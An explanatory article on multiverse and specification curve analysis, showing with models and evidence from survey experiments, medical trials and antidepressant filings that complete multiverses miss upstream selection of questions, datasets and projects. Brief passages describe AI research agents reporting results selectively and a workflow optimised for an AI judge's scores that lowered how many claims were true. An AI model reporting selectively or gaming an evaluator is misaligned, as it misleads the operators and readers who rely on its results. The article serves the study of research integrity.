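# Selective reporting that a complete multiverse analysis cannot detect

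## What does a full multiverse report show, and where does it stop?

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists every defensible way of analysing one dataset to answer one question, runs them all, and publishes all the results. Behavioural scientists and statisticians developed the method in the 2010s because they were concerned that published findings often depended on choices readers could not see. Researchers in sociology, neuroscience and management have since adopted it.

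Most of those findings rest on a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the effect did not exist. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Some significant results are false positives, which occur when there is no real effect. When there is no effect, a researcher who chooses a single test in advance will get a false positive about one time in twenty. The rate rises when the researcher can choose among several tests based on their results.

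Researchers nearly always have a choice of analyses. A team studying stress, for example, has to decide which questionnaire to measure it with, how to handle skipped questions, and whether to adjust for age. This freedom is called analytic flexibility, and it makes results less reliable even when researchers are honest. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse methods for several disciplines, uses the phrase "invisible multiplicity" for the tests that a researcher could have defended but never ran. Researchers rarely correct a p-value for tests they didn't run, even though what they saw in the data may have influenced which analysis they chose.

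### From one analysis to thirty-six

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices (sample, variables, model, error estimate) that yields one result. Short and colleagues show how fast specifications multiply with the example of a study that leaves four decisions open. Researchers could measure the explanatory variable in three ways: with a single questionnaire scale, an average over several scales, or a score that factor analysis extracts from them. They could process the data in two ways, for instance with two different rules for outliers. They could also choose among three suitable statistical models and two methods of estimating the parameters. If every option can be combined with every other, the study has 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications, of which a conventional article would report one.

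Thirty-six is the maximum number of specifications, because some reasonable choices don't work together. A strict rule for discarding outliers and a complex mixed-effects model may each be reasonable, but together they can give unstable results in a small sample. Excluding that pairing removes six specifications and leaves 30. Short and colleagues therefore ask researchers to judge whether they could defend each complete specification to a peer reviewer if it were the only analysis in the paper. They also ask for a written reason for every exclusion, so that readers can check the exclusions for bias.

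Two specifications can pass that test and still measure different things. In a behavioural task, the share of correct answers measures overall accuracy, while the statistic d′ measures sensitivity after correcting for a person's bias towards one response. Both appear in good journals, but a researcher whose theory concerns sensitivity should not treat them as interchangeable. Short and colleagues describe an optional second screen that keeps only specifications equivalent for the researcher's purpose.

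The researcher then runs every remaining analysis and reports the results as a distribution, often as a specification curve. This plots the estimates in order of size, with marks beneath each one showing the choices that produced it. A reader can see whether the estimates cluster and trace outliers to a particular decision.

The work involved used to deter most teams from running a multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave that work to AI agents. One agent listed the analytic choices open in a published paper, another screened them for validity, a third ran the valid combinations, and a fourth reviewed the implementation. The agents produced 1,755 estimates from ten papers. Each paper took some hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars.

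### Could the whole curve be chance?

Even when nearly every estimate in a curve points the same way, the estimates are not independent evidence. They all come from the same data, so one fluke in the data can push them all in the same direction. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced a joint test that takes this into account.

They tried it on a much-disputed finding from 2014 that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Combining the options for five decisions, including which storms to exclude as outliers and how to score a name's femininity, produced 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more.

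Simonsohn and colleagues randomly reassigned the names among the storms to see what chance alone would produce. This kept every other feature of the data but made any link between name and deaths accidental. They did this 500 times, each time running all 1,728 specifications and summarising the resulting curve. The real data produced 37 significant specifications, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets produced at least that many. The p-value for the curve as a whole is therefore 425/500, or 0.85, so the hurricane finding looks like an ordinary product of chance.

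The same test can also come out strongly in a finding's favour. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to a field experiment in which employers received fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. They used three summaries of each curve:

| Summary of the curve | Feminine hurricane names (1,728 specifications) | Distinctively Black names on CVs (90 specifications) |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 3.1 percentage points fewer callbacks (p < 0.002) |
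| Estimates with the predicted sign | 1,704 (p = 0.156) | 90 (p = 0.125) |
| Estimates with the predicted sign and significant | 37 (p = 0.850) | 85 (p < 0.002) |

In the middle row of the table, all 90 specifications of the CV study agreed on the direction of the effect, but about one shuffle in four produced agreement just as complete. (The p-value in the table is half that, because Simonsohn and colleagues give half weight to shuffles that tie with the real data.) Agreement on direction is weak evidence when every specification uses the same data. The CV finding stands out for the size of its estimates and the number that reach significance.

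Shuffling suits studies that randomly assign the key variable. For other studies, Simonsohn and colleagues use bootstrapping, which builds artificial datasets by drawing repeatedly from the real one. The joint test also holds up when the individual models are poor. The 2020 version of *Specification Curve Analysis*, by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, describes a simulation in which each regression alone gave false positives more than 40% of the time because the data broke its assumptions. The joint test's false-positive rate stayed at 5% or just above.

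That protection covers only the specifications on the list. Each of the 500 shuffles runs the same list on the same storms to answer the same question. None includes a step where a disappointed researcher switches to another dataset or outcome, so the p-value does not correct for any such switch the real researcher made.

### What the method was for

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman look back at the purpose of multiverse analysis. Gelman was one of four researchers who named the method in 2016, when they re-analysed a pair of studies that linked women's religious and political attitudes to their fertility and relationship status. The original article had reported a significant result for religiosity in the first study. The four prepared that study's data in 120 reasonable ways, and the result was significant in 7 of them. They used the multiverse as a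 tool for criticism, to show such fragility and find the choices behind it, and they closed by urging researchers "to acknowledge the multiverse of statistical results".

Others have since used multiverse analysis to persuade. In earlier work, Rohrer used a specification curve to argue that birth order makes almost no difference to narrow personality traits such as risk taking, and the great majority of specifications supported this. Still others treat the curve as a way to find the right answer when they do not know how best to analyse their data. Rohrer and colleagues have the most misgivings about this use.

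The main doubt about a multiverse analysis is whether all the options it lists belong there. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that researchers often treat options as arbitrary when theory or measurement makes some of them plainly worse. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is better in every decision, only the specification that combines all five better options should be trusted, and the median of all 32 is close to meaningless.

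Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this on simulated data for 300 people, with the direct effect of inflammation on depression set at 0.20 on a standardised scale. They mechanically combined 19 ways of using four biomarkers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers into a multiverse of 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and some of those had the wrong sign. Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue, which half the specifications did. In the simulated data, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared effect of two variables distorts the estimated relation between them. Del Giudice and Gangestad then screened the options by causal reasoning and quality of measurement, which removed about 99% of the specifications. Two sets of six remained, one for each of two plausible accounts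 of what fatigue does.

A specification curve with scattered results can hide a real effect, but consistent results can also mislead by making an effect look more credible than it is. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result for the most likely one, although its frequency depends on how many near-identical variants the researcher chose to include. Researchers also disagree about which specifications to include. One team ran a specification curve on three datasets about teenagers and digital technology and concluded that any association with well-being is small. Another team ran its own on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media.

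Del Giudice and Gangestad's remedy gives researchers more discretion over which specifications to include, and they ask what prevents people from cherry-picking those that lead to the result they want. They answer that researchers must justify every decision in detail, with evidence or theory. Readers can weigh such a justification, but it is harder for them to tell whether it came before or after the results. Rohrer and colleagues suspect that without preregistration (a public, dated record of the question and the plan, made before the results are known), some researchers will judge options equivalent when that suits their finding.

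### What lies outside the curve

Simonsohn and colleagues call their method a partial solution to selective reporting. They make a fair case that selective reporting is harder to hide in a whole family of analyses than in a single one. In their hurricane example, the analyses vary which storms to exclude, but all start from the same US government list of Atlantic hurricanes. Adding tropical storms, which also have gendered names, would have more than doubled the sample, and named hurricanes elsewhere in the world also kill people. Simonsohn and colleagues thought it sensible to vary the set of storms like this but decided against it, reasoning that most papers' data sources are harder to expand.

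A hypothetical team studies teenagers' sleep using surveys from four countries. In April, it checks whether bedtime predicts maths grades, reading grades, low mood and absence from school, which makes 16 pairings of question and dataset. It finds little until someone suggests scoring absence as ten or more missed days instead of a plain count. With that change, late bedtimes are associated with absence in one country. In June, the team draws up a careful multiverse for that question in that country: three measures of bedtime, two rules for missing answers, three models and two estimators. It runs all 36 specifications and finds a significant link in 33. It then publishes every result, accurately reported, along with the code.

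The complete curve omits a good deal:

- **Other questions.** Maths, reading and mood have disappeared.
- **Other datasets.** The article covers one country, and the team looked at four.
- **Other metrics.** The plain count of missed days, which showed nothing, is not among the 36 specifications.
- **Abandoned projects.** The same team also spent months on screen time and on diet, found nothing, and wrote up neither. Such unreported studies make up what researchers call the file drawer.
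- **The date of the list.** The team wrote its list in June, having seen the link in April. Had it written the same 36 specifications in March, before opening the data, the published figure would look identical.

The reader also doesn't know the denominator, the number of attempts from which the team took its reported result. The article gives the impression of one question and one dataset, but the true count is at least 16, not including the second way of scoring absence or the two abandoned projects. The team also peeked, meaning it learned how outcomes relate to the variable of interest before it fixed the June list.

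A researcher could define the multiverse more broadly. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes multiverses that span many treatments, outcomes and subpopulations, and defines selective reporting as failing to indicate all the combinations the researcher considered. By that standard, the sleep team should report all four outcomes and arguably all four countries. The work on screen time and diet would still be missing, and no re-analysis of the published data could reveal it.

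Rohrer and colleagues describe the limit this way: "The multiverse is not forensic". It requires no record of which analyses a researcher ran, which they consider an advantage. They also note that researchers may leave out a whole multiverse when it fails to support their conclusion. The AI agents that Gao and Xiao used fix their list of analyses before the re-analysis produces any estimates. But they start with the question and data of a published paper, so the re-analysis is still subject to any selection that led to that question and those data being published.

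Results can distort a project at three stages. Upstream selection happens before the analysis, when researchers choose questions, datasets, metrics, runs or entire projects based on the results they give. Analysis-stage selection happens once the question and dataset are settled, when researchers choose specifications in the same way. Write-up misreporting happens when the report does not match the work done, for example because its numbers are invented or contradict the team's own output. A complete and honest multiverse removes most of the room for analysis-stage selection. It does nothing about upstream selection, and it exposes an invented number only if somebody re-runs the code.

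Research agents are AI systems that plan, run and write up studies with little human help. Their operators are the people or organisations that set the agents' tasks and decide which outputs to release. Both can report selectively at all three stages. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) propose making multiverse-style reporting a routine requirement for AI-generated analyses.

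## Why can a chance finding hold in almost every specification?

All the specifications in a multiverse use the same data, so one chance pattern in the data can push all their estimates in the same direction. Simonsohn and colleagues give an extreme case in which all the specifications are the same regression. Any dataset would then make the estimates all positive or all negative, even with no real effect. Real multiverses are less uniform, but a simple model shows how often chance alone can still fill one with significant results.

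### A model of shared luck

Assume that there is no effect. Each specification s gives a z-score, z_s, which is its estimate divided by its standard error. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The model splits each z-score into two parts:

z_s = √ρ·U + √(1−ρ)·E_s

U is the chance variation that all specifications share because they use the same dataset, such as a sample that happens to include many late sleepers who also miss school. E_s is the chance variation specific to one specification, such as the effect of its outlier rule on a few extreme cases. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two specifications' z-scores across many imaginary datasets. At ρ = 0 each specification behaves like a separate study, and at ρ = 1 they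 all give the same z-score. Whatever the value of ρ, each specification on its own has the usual false-positive rate of 5%.

Say that a curve passes if at least 80% of its specifications are significant in the same direction. The sleep team's 33 out of 36 would pass easily. To find how often this happens by chance, fix the dataset's luck at some value u. In a large multiverse, the share of specifications above 1.96 is then

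Φ((√ρ·u − 1.96) / √(1−ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Since Φ(0.842) = 0.8, the curve passes when

u ≥ (1.96 + 0.842·√(1−ρ)) / √ρ.

At ρ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 2.35. A standard normal draw exceeds 2.35 with a probability of about 0.0095. A draw below −2.35 also passes, so the chance of a pass is twice that, or 0.019. When there is no true effect, about one dataset in fifty will still give a passing curve.

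That is lower than the 5% risk of a single analysis chosen in advance, so the multiverse gives some protection, but far less than a reader might expect from dozens of significant results. If the 36 specifications were independent, chance would practically never make 80% of them significant in the same direction.

We can estimate ρ from the shuffled datasets in the previous section. In the CV study, all 90 specifications agreed in sign in about one shuffle in four, and the model matches this rate when ρ is about 0.8. The same calculation for the hurricane study gives about 0.7. These figures are approximate because the model assumes that all specifications are equally correlated, and real ones are not. A multiverse whose options differ only slightly would have a higher ρ.

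### Picking the best of many datasets

When there is no effect, a curve passes with probability π0. If a researcher tries K independent datasets and keeps the best, the chance that at least one curve passes is 1 − (1 − π0)^K. The table shows this chance for four values of ρ.

| Correlation between specifications (ρ) | One dataset | Best of 20 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
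| 0.7 | 0.4% | 7% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.9% | 17% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 32% | 62% |

When specifications are closely related, a researcher who can choose among 50 datasets is more likely than not to find an impressive curve even if there is no real effect. The sleep team looked at 16 pairings of question and dataset. At ρ = 0.9, 16 independent tries would give a 26% chance of at least one pass. The team's actual chance would be somewhat lower, because four outcomes measured on the same teenagers have partly correlated chance results.

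A joint test of the whole curve does not solve this, because it holds the false-positive rate at 5% only for one question on one dataset. A team that applies a valid joint test to 14 independent questions, none with a real effect, has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of getting at least one significant curve. Each test is correct, but it is an error to report one of them as if it were the only one.

### The same claim or different questions?

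How much a reader should discount a passing curve that came from 50 tries depends on what the tries had in common. A team may have tested one claim 50 times on different data, or 50 separate claims once each.

Take the single claim first. Write π1 for the chance that a curve passes when the effect is real, and suppose it is 0.6. A team tests the claim on K independent datasets and reports one passing curve, leaving out the rest. The weight of this evidence is the probability of such a report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

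[1 − (1 − π1)^K] / [1 − (1 − π0)^K]

If a true claim has a 0.6 chance of passing on one try and a false claim has a chance of π0 = 0.019, the ratio is 0.6/0.019, or about 32, which is strong evidence. With 50 tries the ratio falls to about 1.6, because a true claim is almost certain to pass at least once and a false one has a 62% chance.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used the same reasoning for a field in which several teams study one question and at least one announces a significant result. In one example, a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. With 60% power (the chance of detecting a real link), a variant that just reaches p = 0.05 has about 12 chances in 10,000 of being truly linked. If ten teams run similar studies and one of them reports the variant, the formula gives about 2.5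 in 10,000. (Ioannidis prints 1.5.)

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected to the conclusion that findings in busy fields are less likely to be true. They argued that more studies produce more false positives but not a higher proportion of them, so each study is as credible as before. They are right when every result is visible, but the formula applies to a reader who learns only that at least one try succeeded.

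Knowing how many tests were run helps readers weigh a finding, but seeing the unreported results helps more. Suppose the sleep team claims that late bedtimes go with absence among teenagers in general. It tested this claim in four countries, and the claim passed in one. A reader who knows only about the published country will put the evidence ratio at 32. A reader who also knows that there were four tests, but not how the others came out, should put it at 13. A reader who sees all four results should put it at about 2.

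The arithmetic changes when each try tests a different question. Let h be the share of true hypotheses among those the team searches. The chance that a passing result is true is then

h·π1 / [h·π1 + (1 − h)·π0],

and K does not appear. Imagine 1,000 questions with h = 0.1. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 60 pass, and of the 900 false ones, about 17 pass, so 78% of the passing results are true. With h = 0.01, six true and 19 false hypotheses pass, and the figure drops to 24%. Testing 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 would multiply all these counts by ten and leave the percentages alone.

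The next table compares the two cases, starting from a 10% chance that any given hypothesis is true.

| Tries (K) | Same claim: evidence ratio | Same claim: chance it is true | Different questions: chance a passing result is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 11 | 55% | 78% |
| 20 | 3.1 | 26% | 78% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 15% | 78% |

A false claim gets many chances to pass if a team tests it repeatedly, but only one if each try addresses a different question. The last column assumes that the team doesn't favour false results when it picks which passing curve to publish.

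Philosophers have argued over whether the other questions matter at all. *Multiple studies and weak evidential defeat* (Effingham and Price, 2017) sets out Matthew Kotzen's argument that they do not. A vat holds a million dice, of which 1% are loaded to land on six every time. Someone draws a die and rolls three sixes, so the chance that it is loaded is about 69%. Now someone rolls 100,000 dice from the vat three times each and picks one that showed three sixes. The chance that this die is loaded is still about 69%, regardless of the other 99,999 dice.

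Effingham and Price accept that the mere existence of other studies is irrelevant. They object that Kotzen stipulates the share of loaded dice, while nobody knows the share of true hypotheses in a line of research. When the share is unknown, the other results are evidence about it. Fair dice alone would produce about 463 triple sixes in 100,000. If roughly that many turn up, the vat probably holds few loaded dice, and the chosen die is probably fair.

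The same applies to dropped questions. Suppose a reader thinks h, the share of a team's hypotheses that are true, is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If the team's one passing curve was its only attempt, the reader should be about 65% confident in it. That confidence should fall to about 33% if the reader learns that 49 other questions failed, because one pass in 50 is close to what chance alone would produce. K still does not enter the formula, but the failures make the lower value of h more likely.

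### Does cheap search lower the share of true hypotheses?

Ioannidis argued that findings are less likely to be true in fields that test more relationships with less preselection. A researcher who must spend six months on each question has good reason to start with the most plausible ones. If each question takes an afternoon, the same researcher can test many more. When the added questions are less plausible than the early ones, h falls, and so does the chance that a passing result is true.

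AI agents push in this direction. Fa and Culjak (2026) warn in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that once an extra analysis takes almost no effort, agents can produce plausible positive findings faster than anyone can verify them. But an agent that chooses its questions well could search widely and still keep h high.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, measured how well language models choose hypotheses. They used two machine-learning benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, which tabulate the performance of every design or setting, so they could check any claim of the form "this change helps more under that condition". Of all possible claims, 11.4% were true on NAS-Bench-201 and 13.9% on HPOBench. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet proposed ten claims at a time for NAS-Bench-201, 79% were true. When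 it drafted 30 and kept ten, 83% were true, so a larger pool of claims did no harm with a sensible filter.

Other ways of searching did worse. When OpenAI's GPT read the results of 100 low-compute experiments before proposing claims, the share that were true on NAS-Bench-201 fell from 69% to 50%, although more of them held than a panel of other models had expected. Yang and Shi also used an optimiser to rewrite the models' instructions and workflow to raise the scores that an AI judge gave their ideas for novelty and quality. The scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The criterion a search rewards seems to affect h more than the number of ideas it produces.

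It is hard to say how far this applies to survey research, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about neural networks. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own preprints. Social scientists rated the ideas less likely to be true than researchers in other fields did. When deciding whether they would adopt an idea, scientists weighed its probability more than twice as heavily as its novelty, so human choice of questions may help to keep h up. Automated judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings, at 0.35 or less. An operator who lets such a judge choose the questions could therefore lose much of the benefit of human choice.

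Readers could estimate h for a field if its failures were published. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for claims of no effect or no difference. The share of papers without any such claim had been falling until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and then it rose. Language models may contribute to the rise, since all 26 models tested proposed null hypotheses less often than the scientists did, but the timing alone doesn't establish that they caused it.

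### Which remedies need the missing number?

A reader might ask for stronger results, for example by passing a curve only if 80% of its specifications reach p < 0.001 instead of p < 0.05. At ρ = 0.9, this lowers the chance of a false pass from 0.019 to 0.00018, and the best of 50 null datasets passes less than 1% of the time. For different questions with h = 0.01, the chance that a passing result is true rises from 24% to 88%. The reader gets this improvement without needing to know K. Goodman and Greenland similarly argue against Ioannidis that a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05, and that a model that records only "significant" loses this difference.

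Most real effects fail the stricter rule. With the same sample size, an effect that passed 60% of the time under the old rule passes about 13% of the time under the new one. Any fixed threshold also fails if there are enough tries. Among 5,000 independent null datasets, at least one meets the stricter rule 59% of the time. Computing costs would not stop anyone, since an agent's analysis cost about $1.68 in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). To hold the overall risk at 5%, a researcher has to set the threshold according to K.

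Readers can correct for multiple tests only if K is disclosed. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The team with 14 questions would need p < 0.0036 from each joint test, which brings the risk of any false pass back to about 5%. Someone who believes there was only one question will leave the threshold at 5%.

Statisticians have built more refined corrections for multiverses. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends an earlier method to clustered data, such as pupils within schools. That method tests whether an effect appears in at least one plausible specification and adjusts the result for each. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* uses e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid however the analyses depend on one another. Like the joint test, both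 correct only for the analyses on the list, so neither would adjust for the 16 pairings the sleep team looked at in April.

Enlarging the multiverse with similar specifications helps even less, because averaging over them reduces only the chance variation specific to each specification, not the chance variation in the dataset they share. In the model, the average z-score of S specifications has variance ρ + (1−ρ)/S. At ρ = 0.9, going from 36 specifications to 1,000 lowers this variance from 0.903 to 0.900.

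Miao and colleagues' m-value has the same limit. It is the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A small m-value suggests that somebody picked an unusual analysis. But if chance produced the effect in the dataset itself, the whole range of results shifts with it, and the reported result's m-value won't be unusually small.

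A chance finding is less likely to pass when the specifications are more varied, because variety lowers ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the best of 50 null datasets passes only 1.5% of the time. To lower ρ that far, a team would probably have to include other outcomes or samples, which brings some of its upstream choices into the multiverse. The results then become harder to combine. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* gives the example of gender and salary. The overall gap may partly reflect different careers, while a gap between people in the same job with the same experience suggests discrimination, so a median of the two has no clear meaning.

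### Why fresh data help

An independent dataset has a new draw of U, so a fluke that passed on the old dataset has only a 0.95% chance of passing again in the same direction, however many tries it took to find. A real effect still has a 60% chance. One successful replication therefore multiplies the odds that the effect is real by about 63.

The replication raises the evidence ratio for the claim tested on 50 datasets from 1.6 to about 100. If the claim started with a 10% chance of being true, it now has a 92% chance. For different questions with h = 0.01, the chance that the finding is true rises from 24% to 95%. The reader still needs K or h to work out the starting point, but the strength of the replication's evidence doesn't depend on either.

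Re-analysing the old data can't show whether a finding would hold in new data. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms of depression (p = 0.0006), and the other found no association (p = 0.855). A full multiverse would show the reader both analyses, but not whether the association exists outside that survey. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers should treat such results as hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

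Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how much replication raises the chance that a finding is true when readers can see the whole set of studies. Suppose there is one true relationship for every ten false ones, and ten teams with 80% power test the same relationship. The chance that the relationship is real is about 20% if readers know only that at least one team found a significant result, and 90% if they know that at least three did. Moonesinghe and colleagues stress that this gain requires full transparency and non-selective reporting.

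Teams can also report replications selectively. If a team tries its finding on ten new datasets and reports only a success, that success multiplies the evidence by 11 instead of 63. With 50 new datasets, the figure is 2.6. The sleep team already had data from three other countries in which the link did not appear. It could search for a fifth country where the link does appear and present that result as an independent confirmation.

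The same can happen to whole projects. An operator might require every project to include a discovery dataset and a single replication, then release only the projects in which both succeed. A null project passes this rule only about once in 5,500 attempts. But across 5,000 null projects, there is a 59% chance that at least one passes, and its report would contain two complete multiverse analyses that agree.

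Even an honest replication removes only the effect of chance in the original sample. If poorer teenagers both go to bed later and miss more school, the link between bedtime and absences will reappear in country after country, even if bedtime causes none of the absences. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to measure family income well or run an experiment that changes when teenagers go to bed.

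## How often do people drop questions, outcomes and whole studies?

An article seldom shows what its authors left out. To measure the omissions, researchers need a separate record of the work that was started, such as a funder's archive, an ethics committee's files or a regulator's database. The few such records that exist show that researchers often drop outcomes and whole studies, and that significant results are usually more likely to be reported.

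### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS) is a US programme, funded by the National Science Foundation, that runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Researchers compete to have their experiments run. A typical experiment randomly varies an image or the wording of a question and compares the answers. TESS archives the studies it has run, whatever they found.

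In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced what happened to 221 of the 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. They searched for manuscripts and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. The researchers described their results as strongly supporting their hypotheses in 41% of the studies, mixed in 37% and null in 22%. About 60% of the studies with strong support were published, compared with half of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results.

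Most of this gap arose before any journal editor was involved. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the studies with null results, but they wrote up nearly all of those with strong results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results was not significantly related to whether the study was published.

Poor study quality is an unlikely explanation, because TESS reviewers accepted fewer than a quarter of proposals and required adequate sample sizes. Franco and colleagues expect more bias in research on cheap or ready-made data, where abandoning a study wastes less effort.

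Twenty-six researchers who had not written up a null result also gave detailed replies. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given the project lower priority and turned to other work. Two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples (people who are easy to recruit, such as students). Even a complete multiverse analysis of those smaller samples would have left out the larger, more representative sample that produced the null result.

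### Outcomes missing from published articles

TESS also publishes its questionnaires, so outsiders can check which measurements an article reported. In *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits did this for 32 published psychology studies. The questionnaires contained 15.4 outcome variables on average, and the articles mentioned 10.4. About 72% of the articles left out at least one outcome, 41% left out an experimental condition, and only eight of the 32 reported all outcomes and conditions.

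For 17 of these studies, they ran the unreported tests themselves. The median p-value was 0.02 for reported tests and 0.35 for unreported ones. About two thirds of the reported tests were significant, compared with a quarter of the unreported ones. They could not confirm that the original researchers had run every unreported test, but TESS strictly limits the number of questions, so researchers probably had a reason for each one they included. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015) found a similar pattern in political science in *Underreporting in political science survey experiments*, where about 80% of papers failed to report all conditions and outcomes.

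Medical trials allow a stricter comparison because their protocols list the outcomes in advance. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, obtained the protocols of 274 randomised trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. They found published articles for 102 trials. The other 172 were never started, never finished or never published.

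The 102 published trials had 3,736 outcomes in total. In the typical trial, half of the benefit outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes lacked the detail a later reviewer would need to combine them with other trials. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant benefit outcomes as for non-significant ones. If non-significant benefit outcomes had a 50% chance of full reporting, significant ones would have a chance of about 71%. For harm outcomes, the odds ratio was 4.7, but this estimate is much less certain because it comes from only 18 trials.

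A trial's primary outcome is the one its researchers choose in advance as the main test of the treatment. Chan and colleagues found that in 51 of the 82 trials that defined one, researchers had demoted, dropped, promoted or added a primary outcome between the protocol and the article. The researchers had made a formal amendment with the ethics committee in only two trials. When Chan and colleagues asked the trial researchers about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who answered said there were none, although the documents showed otherwise.

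The problem has continued in more recent trials. Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in late 2015 and found that 42% of the outcomes specified in advance went unreported (cited in Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023, *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*).

### The antidepressant trials

A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify its methods in advance, and later submit the results, including the raw data. The FDA therefore sees trials that doctors may never read about. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials.

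| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with FDA | Article presented trial as positive, against FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, whereas the FDA judged 51% of the registered trials positive. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement, the primary outcome had not reached significance, and the authors highlighted another result as if it were the main one. Nine of the 11 omitted the primary result.

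Turner and colleagues also measured how much these omissions exaggerated the drugs' benefit, which they expressed as the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The average was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files. For the trials published in journals, it was 0.37 by the FDA's figures and 0.41 by the journals' own. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way journal articles reported the published trials accounts for roughly 0.04. The drugs still beat placebo when all the trials were counted, so selective publication inflated a real effect in this case.

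Reporting has improved since. In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants had an article that matched the FDA's judgment, as did seven of the 15 negative ones. Only three of the 36 older trials that the FDA had not judged positive had such an article.

### Are the missing results mostly null?

*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 5,000 hypotheses that researchers had registered for 318 studies in economists' public registry for randomised trials. Eight to nine years after registration, only 42% of the hypotheses had a publicly available result. But 64% of the available results were null, so economists who run registered trials do report many null findings.

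When the team then sent researchers a partly completed report on their own study, the researchers supplied new estimates for 10% of the missing hypotheses and explanations for another 16%. The new estimates included about the same share of null results as the earlier ones. Many of the explanations were mundane, and in about half of the explained cases, the planned programme had failed or never taken place, or nobody had collected the data.

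Most of the missing hypotheses remained unexplained, and researchers with something to hide may have been less willing to answer. The count also gives every hypothesis equal weight, although a paper can report twenty null results in its tables and build its title and abstract on the one significant result. Even so, the registry shows that a difference between a study's plan and its article does not prove that anyone chose what to report based on the results.

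### One policy change, hundreds of outcomes

Most observational research has no registry, but in finance researchers can at least trace the published tests. Many papers reuse the same few natural experiments because good ones are scarce. A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control, such as a new law, that affects some firms and not others, much as a random draw would.

In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended a restriction on short selling (selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less) for 1,000 stocks to learn how the restriction affected trading. It chose every third stock from a list ordered by trading volume and kept the restriction for the other 2,000. More than 80 papers have since used this pilot, known as Regulation SHO, to study other matters, including corporate innovation, workplace safety and how analysts round their forecasts.

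In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) counted 434 outcomes that researchers had tested with Regulation SHO and another 114 tested with state laws that made corporate takeovers harder. They treat all the tests on one event as a single family, because each contributes to the question of what that event changed. They point out that if each researcher's tests formed a separate family, one researcher could avoid any correction for multiple testing by asking a different person to press "enter" for each test.

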